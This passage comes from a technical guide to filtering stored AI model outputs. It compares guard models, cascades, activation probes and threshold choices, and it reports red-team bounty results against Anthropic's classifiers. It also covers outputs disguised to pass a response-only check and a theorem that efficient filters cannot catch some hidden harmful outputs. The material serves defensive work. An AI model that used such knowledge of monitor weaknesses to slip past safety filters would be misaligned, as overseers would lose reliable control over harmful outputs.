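According to Meta's own figures, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe responses in English and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. In French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, it caught 43% on average and wrongly flagged 3%. An operator with users in those languages should expect the model to miss many prohibited responses.

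Qwen3Guard has a clear lead over Llama Guard 4, and judging by RealGuard's figures, this is not just the Qwen Team favouring its own model. Qwen3Guard can treat "controversial" text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the team raised its averages slightly by using whichever mode did better on each test set. Using strict mode throughout would lower the average on English responses from 83.9% to 83.6%. The Chinese comparison is less fair, because one of the four test sets covers political topics that Qwen3Guard's policy includes and Llama Guard's does not. Llama Guard 4 averages about 68% on the other three.

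Whether a detector runs in strict or loose mode can matter far more than which model it uses. On a set of Arabic prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 88.4% in strict mode and 43.5% in loose mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested the same model across more than ten languages and found the reverse, with 87.1% in loose mode and 78.9% in strict mode. The test sets reflect different policies, so these scores partly measure how well a detector's policy matches the labellers'. When Ovalle and colleagues had two language models compare the labels in six public response sets with their own policy, both models rejected 16% of the labels. Operators should therefore label a sample of their own stored responses before choosing a detector.

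Like precision, F1 depends on prevalence. The hypothetical filter in the first section would have an F1 of about 28% at a prevalence of 0.1%, but about 89% on a test set in which half the responses were prohibited.

The Qwen Team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but the team tested it on responses in only 17 of them. Its performance on responses in the rest is largely unknown.

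### Qwen3Guard's token-by-token version

Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as the main model generates it. To train it, the team had to find where each unsafe response became unsafe. They cut the response off after each token and had several models continue the text. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and a separate model judged the text so far to be unsafe, the team marked that token as the starting point and gave every later token the same label.

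The detector flags a response only after two consecutive tokens look unsafe, so a single odd word does not trigger a flag. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 81.1% on the English responses, against 83.9% for the standard version. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses, and the detector's first flag fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of them. It was slower on responses that included the model's reasoning, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

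The streaming version saves a lot of computation if the operator wants verdicts during generation, because the standard version would have to reprocess all the text so far at each check. Checking a 1,024-token response every 32 tokens would mean processing 16,896 tokens, over 16 times the length of the response. A storage check needs only one verdict on the finished text, so the more accurate standard version is the better choice. The streaming version is also poorly suited to redaction, because its training labels mark where unsafe content begins but not where it ends.

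### Models that apply a written policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes the operator's policy and a text as input and returns a label with its reasoning. It comes in 20 and 120 billion parameter versions. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. By contrast, according to TRACE, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard neither accept custom categories nor give reasons with their labels.

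OpenAI's guide recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples, including acceptable examples that are close to the boundary. It suggests a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can process about 10,000, and advises against vague words such as "generally". Adding more policies to the same prompt makes the model slightly less accurate. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies on teen safety, for live filtering or later review.

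Whether the bleach paragraph is blocked would depend on the policy's wording. A rule against any text that describes how a toxic gas forms would block it, but a rule against instructions for using such a gas to hurt people, with safety warnings listed as acceptable, would let it through. The reasoning can help the operator find a badly written rule, but it can also refer to rules that are not in the policy. It may also repeat parts of the response, so the operator should not save it to an ordinary log.

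OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests of classification. In the first, which was in-house, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. Scores under this rule can be much lower than a model's accuracy on each policy. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

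The other two tests used public data. Both sizes scored an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, and they scored 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat, which consists of user queries to a chatbot. Other researchers use both sets to test the filtering of requests, so neither result is strong evidence of how well the models filter responses. Ovalle and colleagues tested both, and the smaller model's F1 was 76.5% on requests but 67.9% on responses. For comparison, their own classifier, which they had trained on the policy used in the test, scored 89.0% on responses.

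OpenAI's report includes a test in 14 languages, but it measured how well the models answered exam questions, not how well they classified text. YuFeng-XGuard provides better evidence. Its smaller model averaged 84.7% across the languages tested, compared with 63.3% for Llama Guard 4.

The main drawback is the computing and time required. In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest reasoning setting and used about three times as much computing as their classifier, which writes nothing. Qwen3Guard 8B used 2.8 times as much as their classifier, so the policy-reading model doesn't need much more computing than some ordinary classifiers, but writing so many tokens one after another takes time. OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing to this kind of reasoning in some of its launches, and says that a classifier trained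 on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

### Which detector suits which content

Hashes are the obvious choice for detecting known images of child sexual abuse. Detecting new text about such abuse requires a classifier or a model given the written policy, and both are hard to evaluate because the law limits the creation of test material. Regular expressions suit phone numbers and passwords that follow a fixed format.

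Detecting weapons instructions calls for a classifier fine-tuned on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples, because a general guard model may not be accurate enough. When Ovalle and colleagues set each model to flag at most 5% of safe responses, their classifier caught 88% of the harmful responses about biological weapons, while the best other model caught 54%.

Signature rules can identify copies of known malware with little compute, but new code needs a classifier that can examine the whole program. A model that takes the written policy as input is most useful when a rule is new or changes often, or when the operator has too few examples to train a classifier. Meta warns that detecting defamation, copyright violations and false claims about elections may require current facts, which Llama Guard 4 cannot look up.

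### The theoretical limit on output filters

Better training data cannot make a detector catch all prohibited content. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, some models could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones.

An output filter can be defined as an algorithm that receives a prompt and an answer and determines whether to flag the answer as harmful. Under this definition, the filter must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time cannot grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A function called the harmfulness oracle, *H*, determines what is actually harmful by giving every possible output a number, with zero for a benign output and higher numbers for more harmful ones. Neither the model nor the filter can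 call *H* while running, although both may have learned from examples of harmful and benign outputs.

The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can set such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a chosen, much longer time, even with many computers working in parallel. The proof uses a puzzle that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. The setter multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and asks for the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. Without the primes, the solver apparently has to square *r* again and again, *t* times. The setter can take a shortcut by first replacing 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

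For example, let *n* = 55, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times, keeping only the remainder at each step, and gets 16. The setter knows that 55 is 5 × 11, so they can divide the exponent, 1,024, by 4 × 10 = 40 and use the remainder, 24, as the new exponent. The result is the same, because 2^24 also leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. The shortcut saves almost no work here but an enormous amount when *t* is in the trillions. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, so that remains an assumption.

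The theorem starts with any language model *M* whose outputs are varied enough, and any oracle *H*. It states that a second model *M′* and a second oracle *H′* exist with these properties:

- *H′* and *H* agree on almost everything that *M* writes.
- *H′* rates the outputs of *M′* as harmful.
- No filter that runs within 2^(*ελ*) steps can distinguish the outputs of *M′* from those of *M* with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

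Here *λ* sets the size of the puzzle and *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A filter that blocked *M′* would have to block the harmless outputs of *M* about equally often. This is true even if the filter has more computing power than the model, as long as the filter stays within the limit.

The outputs of *M′* in this proof in effect contain a hidden puzzle, and *H′* classifies them as harmful because of the puzzle's solution, which no efficient filter can find. A synthesis route, by contrast, is dangerous because people can read and follow it, so an expert or a good enough classifier can recognise it. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are "trivial to construct" when harm is easy to judge. They give the harder case of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Malware can also be hard to judge, because what a program does may depend on where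 and when it runs.

Ball and colleagues also concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks before. In 2016, thieves used one such weakness to take more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. This is a good reason not to treat a passed check as proof that a response is safe, especially if the operator distrusts the model that wrote it. Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That follows if "safe" means guaranteed for every possible model. The theorem does not establish how often a filter will miss ordinary malware or weapons instructions from the models people use now, which only testing can measure.

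## Combining cheap and expensive detectors

Running a capable detector on every response takes a lot of compute. Nearly all responses are harmless, so an operator can avoid most of this computation with a cascade, in which a lightweight detector checks every response and passes only the suspicious ones to the capable one.

### What a cascade costs and what it can miss

Suppose the cheap detector costs *c1* per response, the expensive one costs *c2*, and the cheap one escalates a share *e* of all responses. Then:

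```
cost per response = c1 + e × c2
```

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage cascade that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per response, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units, which is 57% less than running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that average, so making it more efficient would save much more compute than escalating fewer responses.

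A cascade is worth using only if *e* is below 1 − *c1*/*c2*, which is two thirds here. Few general assistants would come near that limit, but an application for virologists might if its first stage escalates anything about viruses.

Running the expensive detector only on responses that the cheap one escalates reduces cost, but it also reduces recall, because the expensive detector never checks the prohibited responses that the cheap one misses. Overall recall is the cheap detector's recall multiplied by the share of escalated prohibited responses that the expensive detector blocks, so it can never exceed the cheap detector's recall. For example, if 100 of 100,000 responses are prohibited, the cheap detector might escalate 10,000 responses, including 95 of the prohibited ones. If the expensive detector blocks 84 of those 95, overall recall is 84%, and a perfect expensive detector would raise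 it only to 95%.

Operators set the first stage's threshold low because a false alarm there triggers a second check rather than wrongly blocking a response. The second stage's task is also easier, since about 1% of the responses it checks are prohibited, compared with 0.1% of all traffic.

The five responses that the first stage missed are hard to find afterwards because they are among the 90,000 it did not escalate. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any, so operators have to measure the first stage's recall on labelled examples.

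### Judging a response together with its request

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, from 2025, worked as a pair. One checked the request, and the other checked the response without access to the request. Further testing showed that the response classifier could miss outputs that a model had disguised to look harmless when read without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the request. It checks the request first, then the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it.

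To compare the two designs, Anthropic offered maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, to people who could break them. Participants had to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details. In the paper, an attack counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as well as one from a model with no safeguards.

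Participants found 13 such attacks on Anthropic's re-creation of the older system in 695,000 queries, and two on the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and, by the participants' own estimates, took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one of the two attacks on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

This is encouraging, but the drop to two vulnerabilities could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

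An exchange classifier can also rely too heavily on the request. Lenin and colleagues found this fault in a filter by testing it on safe and unsafe responses to the same request. Anthropic's exchange classifier seems to be at risk of this because it is the company's existing request classifier, used without retraining. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, shows whether harmful answers get through, but it would not reveal harmless answers blocked because the request looked alarming.

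When an application saves a response, it can usually check the request and response together because the request is still in memory. Later scans may have only the response, since caches and training sets often omit the requests, so the operator should check both together before the first write.

### Adding a cheaper first stage

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the older pair because it used a larger model to check responses. Anthropic's next system was the cascade in the cost example above. Its second stage was a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, and its first stage was an internal model about a third that size. Both judged whole exchanges. The team set the first stage's threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of attacks collected in earlier red-teaming.

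Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 11, with a roughly 5% chance of finding five or fewer, so this is better evidence for exchange classifiers than the smaller test. None of the five worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the bounty programme found attacks that worked on all eight questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

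### Probing the model's activations

The first stage still made up most of the cost, and Anthropic cut it by using computations that the main model had already done. A language model represents each token it reads or writes as a list of numbers at every layer. These numbers are called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them, as Iris Content Guard's classification head does with its own model's numbers:

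```
z_t = W · a_t + b
p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(-z_t))
```

Here *a_t* contains the activations from all layers at token *t*, *z_t* is the raw score and *p_t* is the probability that the exchange is harmful. Unlike Iris Content Guard, the probe does not need a separate language model to process the text. For a main model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

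A probe that judged tokens one at a time would raise many false alarms, so during training the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens:

```
s_t = (z_t + z_(t-1) + ... + z_(t-15)) / 16
```

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −3. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is about −2.3, which gives 9%. Once deployed, the probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because the software then has to store only one number.

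Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with a paragraph of ordinary chemistry that could equally begin a harmless one. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how strongly the probe suspects harm there:

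```
w_t  = exp(s_t / τ) / (sum of exp(s_k / τ) over all positions k)
loss = sum over t of w_t × loss_t
```

The term *loss_t* is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. It equals −log(*q_t*) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − *q_t*) if it is harmless, where *q_t* is the probability corresponding to *s_t*. The constant *τ*, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on the most suspicious positions.

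For example, take an exchange with three positions, whose averaged scores are −4, −2 and 3. The last position gets over 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.07, because the low scores at the first two positions add little to it. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.06. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.03, which heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm. That suits live filtering, where one flag stops the rest of the response.

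The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts had not been used in training. With every detector set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe let through fewer attacks than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the Haiku-based one. Averaging and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. Using fewer layers made the probe worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, an important weakness when storing scientific work.

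Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than either alone, and much better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than a second classifier's were, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the team chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges it used for testing.

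### The production system

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The decision then depends on both scores:

```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

These are the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. Including the classifier's score lowers the probability of harm from 88% to 44%, and whether the system blocks the response depends on the threshold. The cap on recall still applies because the classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates.

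From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

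The table compares all four systems. Costs are relative to the older pair of classifiers, which counts as 100.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
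| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The costs fit the cascade formula well. If the two-stage cascade costs 27.8 and that is 0.433 times the cost of its second stage, the second stage costs about 64. The probe is almost free, so the formula predicts 0.055 × 64, or 3.5, for the production system. (Cunningham and colleagues also state that the newer second stage alone was three times cheaper than the original exchange classifier, which would make it 50, so the published figures agree only roughly.)

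Anthropic estimates that adding the filter to a model increases compute by roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. The 3.5 figure is not a measure of this increase.

The production system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but one vulnerability is too few to support a ranking. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced at most one vulnerability about half the time. The evidence supports only the claim that adding the probe cut computation about eightfold without any visible loss of protection.

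The cheapest system would refuse 500 out of a million exchanges, compared with 360 for the two-stage cascade. The probe's false alarms on scientific requests may explain part of the difference, but the systems ran at different times and the traffic may have changed. An operator with a modest volume of responses might reasonably pay more for the cascade, particularly if the responses are scientific and a wrongly blocked response is lost.

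### Why the older system has two refusal rates

The introduction to the same paper gives the earlier generation a refusal rate of 0.38%, five times the 0.073% in its table. The higher figure comes from Anthropic's 2025 paper on the original system. The lower one comes from a version that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison. They fine-tuned its request classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the public chatbot conversations. They do not explain the difference between the two rates. Different thresholds probably account for much of it, and the live traffic may have differed too.

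Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is about 32% when measured against the rebuilt system. The second comparison seems fairer because the same team built both systems and tested them in similar ways.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries that the system refused. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the figure measures how often the system flagged a query, not how often it was wrong.

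### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier cascade in which fast classifiers first scan all conversations for content about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. Some classifiers use the model's activations and others use the text. A flag from any one of them escalates the content to the second tier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. This model classifies the response by which part of a written list of threats it falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk responses.

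Using several first-tier classifiers in this way raises recall, because a prohibited response gets past the first tier only if all of them miss it. It also raises the share of responses sent to the second tier. A topic classifier is easier to build than a harm classifier, and it should keep costs low for a general assistant, where few conversations concern pathogens. It would save little for a biology company, and could even raise costs. If 90% of that company's responses went to the second tier and the first tier cost a third as much, the cascade would cost 1.23 times as much as running the second tier alone.

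For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that can pause a response partway through for a separate check of whether it is harmful. If it is not, the response resumes. The company trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so replacing a model also means replacing its classifiers.

The best public figures for OpenAI's biology safeguards come from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which tested GPT-6 Astra with the BioTIER prompts. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures cover the whole configuration, including the model's own refusals, so they cannot show how much of either change came from the monitor.

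A newer test separates the effects of the layers a little better. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places its November models at the company's "High" level of biological and chemical capability, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports tests of one of these models in versions with and without the separate classifiers. In one benchmark, an early version without them rarely refused requests, whereas every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then corrected the model itself. The classifiers had apparently compensated for a fault in the model's training, which is a good reason for a storage check not to depend on the model's refusals.

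### Keywords before a classifier

The first stage can be much simpler than a probe if the text is already stored. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training documents so that a model would not learn biology relevant to weapons. Their results concern scientific papers and web pages rather than model responses, but their filter had the same task as a check on stored outputs.

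The team used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects, then had it check each term, which left 6,178. A document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples. The classifier split long documents into pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold. The team set that threshold at about 0.01, low enough to remove roughly 5% of the text in the final phase of training.

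On labelled test documents, the keyword list had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on another, far too low for a filter that deletes whatever it flags. In a cascade, those false alarms only gave the classifier more documents to check. Of the documents for the final phase, the keyword list sent 9.36% to the classifier and the classifier removed 4.96%, so it returned nearly half of those it received.

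O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of the second stage by training otherwise similar models with and without it in the final phase. On a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, an unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the model filtered by keywords alone 39.9%, and the model filtered by the cascade 41.2%. On the questions that were hardest to answer by elimination, the cascade model showed slightly less of the unwanted knowledge, scoring 33.9% against 34.7% for the keyword-only model. The classifier had kept almost half of the escalated documents from being discarded, with little or no loss of protection.

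Looking up keywords takes so little computing that the team left it out of its estimate. Filtering all the training text with both stages would use 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and about 70% of that would go on building the filter rather than running it. An operator with a smaller store would still have to build a filter, so building could take up a much larger share of the computing used for filtering.

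The 98% recall may not hold for chat responses. The keywords came from scientific papers, and much of the test material consisted of similar papers. A model explaining a procedure to a beginner might use everyday words, and a short answer is less likely than a long paper to contain two technical terms. Keywords make a sensible first stage for stored lab reports. Before using them on general conversation, an operator should check how many known prohibited responses the list would miss.

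### What a text-only storage check can reuse

Applications that call a hosted model through an API receive its text but not its activations, so they cannot run a probe. They can still use an exchange classifier and a cascade. Anthropic's two-stage cascade reads only text, and its cost of 27.8, against 3.5 with a probe, gives a rough idea of how much more an operator pays without one. The provider may already run a probe, in which case the application can use the provider's refusal signal as a free extra detector.

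Averaging scores also works for detectors that don't use activations, but Cunningham and colleagues found only a modest gain from combining two text classifiers. Combining detectors built in different ways, such as a fine-tuned classifier and a model that applies a written policy, may help more. The operator must put the raw scores on comparable scales before averaging them, and should choose the weights on one set of examples and test them on another.

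Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines have access to the models' activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes a detector that tracks how strongly a model's activations point towards harm from one layer to the next. It stores only 262 kilobytes for a model with 32 layers. Its best average F1 across eight public test sets was 89.3%, compared with 87.8% for the strongest of four separate guard models, which the paper does not name. The detector judges requests rather than responses, so operators could use it to choose which exchanges to check more closely before storage, but not to approve what the model wrote.

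A probe has to run while the model is generating the response, because the software normally discards the activations afterwards. Keeping them would be impractical. For the 46-layer model, they would take up about 377 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or 377 megabytes for a 1,000-token response. Cunningham and colleagues found it quicker to recompute activations than to load saved ones, even when training their probes. The application should instead keep the probe's highest score for each response and pass that score to the storage check.

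A storage check can also use a slower second stage than a live filter can. Suppose a small exchange classifier uses 1 unit of compute per response and a policy-reading model uses 20. If the classifier escalates 2% of responses, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 units per response. The other 98% can go straight into the store, while the escalated responses might wait several seconds for a verdict, or several minutes if the policy-reading model processes them in batches.

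## Choosing a threshold between missed content and over-blocking

A storage check produces a score, however many detectors it combines, and the operator has to decide how high that score must be before the check blocks a response.

### Deriving the threshold from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that a response is prohibited, *C_FP* the cost of blocking a permitted response and *C_FN* the cost of saving a prohibited one. Blocking is a mistake only if the response was permitted, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*. Saving is a mistake only if the response was prohibited, so its expected cost is *p* × *C_FN*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

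```
(1 - p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)
```

The rule comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), and this version assumes that correct decisions carry no penalty. The threshold then depends only on how many times worse a miss is than an over-block. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 100 times worse, it is 1/101, or about 0.01, and if a miss is 10,000 times worse, it is about 0.0001. An operator who believes a miss is 10,000 times worse should therefore block a response that has a 99.98% chance of being harmless.

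The operator can also send doubtful outputs to a reviewer. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative losses of 1 for a wrong block, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. Let *p* be the probability that an output is prohibited. If the reviewer never made a mistake, review would have a lower expected loss than saving when 100*p* is above 0.5, and a lower expected loss than blocking when 1 − *p* is above 0.5. The operator should then save outputs with *p* below 0.005, block those with *p* above 0.5 and send the rest to the reviewer. Without a reviewer, the operator would have to block everything with *p* above about 0.01.

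### When the scores are not probabilities

The rule requires calibrated scores, which means that 20% of the responses scored 0.2 are prohibited, and likewise for every other score. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, developers can set a threshold directly from how harmful each type of error is if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Otherwise, they have to tune the threshold on labelled examples.

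Guard models' confidence scores have been poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. They grouped each model's predictions by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps. When the models classified responses, the average gap was 11.4 percentage points for the best model and 24 for Llama Guard 3. With errors of that size, there is little reason to treat a score of 0.0001 as a literal probability.

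The gap also depended on which model wrote the responses. For Llama Guard 2, it was about 6 points on responses from Qwen and 39 on responses from Zephyr, both open models. An operator who replaces the main model may therefore need a new threshold even if the detector stays the same.

A threshold set mainly to avoid misses can flag almost all harmless content. Lan and colleagues set one this way for a GPT-5.5 judge that detects prompt injection, in which text contains instructions meant to take over a model. At the resulting threshold of 0.0527, the judge missed no attacks among the examples used to set it but flagged 98.6% of the harmless items. Because the study concerned prompt injection, its results apply to output filters only by analogy.

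A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the raw score *z* by a constant *T* before converting it to a probability:

```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(-z / T))
```

Lan and colleagues fitted *T* for one of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifiers. This made the classifier less overconfident, raising the average probability it gave to the attacks it missed from 0.01 to 0.29, but it still missed the same 39,119 attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Scaling never changes which of two items has the higher score, so it cannot help a detector tell them apart.

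Even a well-calibrated detector goes wrong if prohibited responses are much rarer in the store than in the data used to calibrate it. Suppose half of that data was prohibited, and the detector gives a new response a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a store where one response in 100,000 is prohibited, the odds are about 100,000 times lower, and the probability is about 0.00009. An operator who thinks a miss is 10,000 times worse than a wrong block should, just barely, save that response. (This assumes that the prohibited responses in the store resemble those in the calibration data, and likewise for the permitted ones.)

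To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 responses near the threshold are prohibited, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 of them and find none that are prohibited. Most operators will instead have to decide how many wrong blocks they can tolerate and choose a threshold that stays within that limit.

### One prohibited response in 100,000

Suppose a store receives ten million responses, 100 of them prohibited. Its filter blocks 90% of the prohibited responses (its recall) and 0.05% of the permitted ones (its false-positive rate).

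```
correct blocks = 0.90 × 100          = 90
wrong blocks   = 0.0005 × 9,999,900  ≈ 5,000
precision      = 90 / 5,090          ≈ 1.8%
```

A reviewer who took two minutes on each blocked response would need about 170 hours, and all but three of those hours would be spent on permitted ones.

The filter may still be worth running. It makes about 56 wrong blocks for each correct one, so it does more good than harm if a miss is more than 56 times as bad as a wrong block. Lowering the threshold needs a separate calculation. If a lower threshold raised recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%, the filter would catch five more prohibited responses and wrongly block another 45,000 permitted ones, or 9,000 for each extra catch. That change is worthwhile if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, even though precision would fall to 0.2%. An operator who finds this result absurd probably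 doesn't believe that a miss is that much worse.

The flag rate in the original example is 5,090 out of ten million, or 0.051%, which is close to the false-positive rate only because prohibited responses are so rare. If 1% of responses were prohibited, the same filter would flag 0.95% of traffic, while its false-positive rate would still be 0.05%. A sudden rise in the flag rate can therefore mean either that the detector has broken or that somebody is misusing the model. The flag rate does limit the number of wrong blocks, so Anthropic's production flag rate of 0.05% allows at most 500 per million exchanges. To estimate the actual number, somebody has to read a sample of the blocked responses.

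Confusing rates with counts can also make a cautious policy look lax. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes choosing thresholds that minimise a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 5 for the miss rate, 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless items that resemble harmful ones. In a store like the one above, one percentage point of misses is a single response, while one percentage point of wrong blocks on ordinary traffic is about 100,000 responses. With one test set of each kind, each miss would therefore count 10,000 times as much as each wrong block on ordinary traffic, even though the miss rate has a tenth of the weight.

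### A test of output review

Few studies measure what checking the response adds to checking the request. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured this in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, using Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that answers a developer's question with a probability. They tested it on 970 prompts, of which 720 were labeled harmful (520 from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 200 from XSTest). The other 250 were XSTest's safe prompts, worded to look dangerous.

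The study compared three configurations. In the first, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered without any external filter. In the second, Jev scored each request and blocked those at 0.5 or above. The third blocked requests at 0.9 or above and let those below 0.3 straight through. For requests in between, the language model wrote an answer, which Jev scored and blocked at 0.5 or above. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also used the recorded results to reconstruct the third configuration without this output review, shown in the last row of the table.

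| Configuration | AdvBench answered, of 520 | XSTest unsafe answered, of 200 | All harmful-labelled answered, of 720 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 349 | 178 | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Request filter | 2 | 15 | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Tiers with output review | 3 | 37 | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Tiers without output review | 5 | 42 | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) |

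Output review, the part most like a storage check, did not do well. Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, which cut answers to prompts labelled harmful from 47 to 40 but raised refusals of safe prompts from 4 to 10. One of the two researchers read the 13 blocked answers and found six harmless. With so few cases, the true share of wrong blocks could be anywhere from about 23% to 71%.

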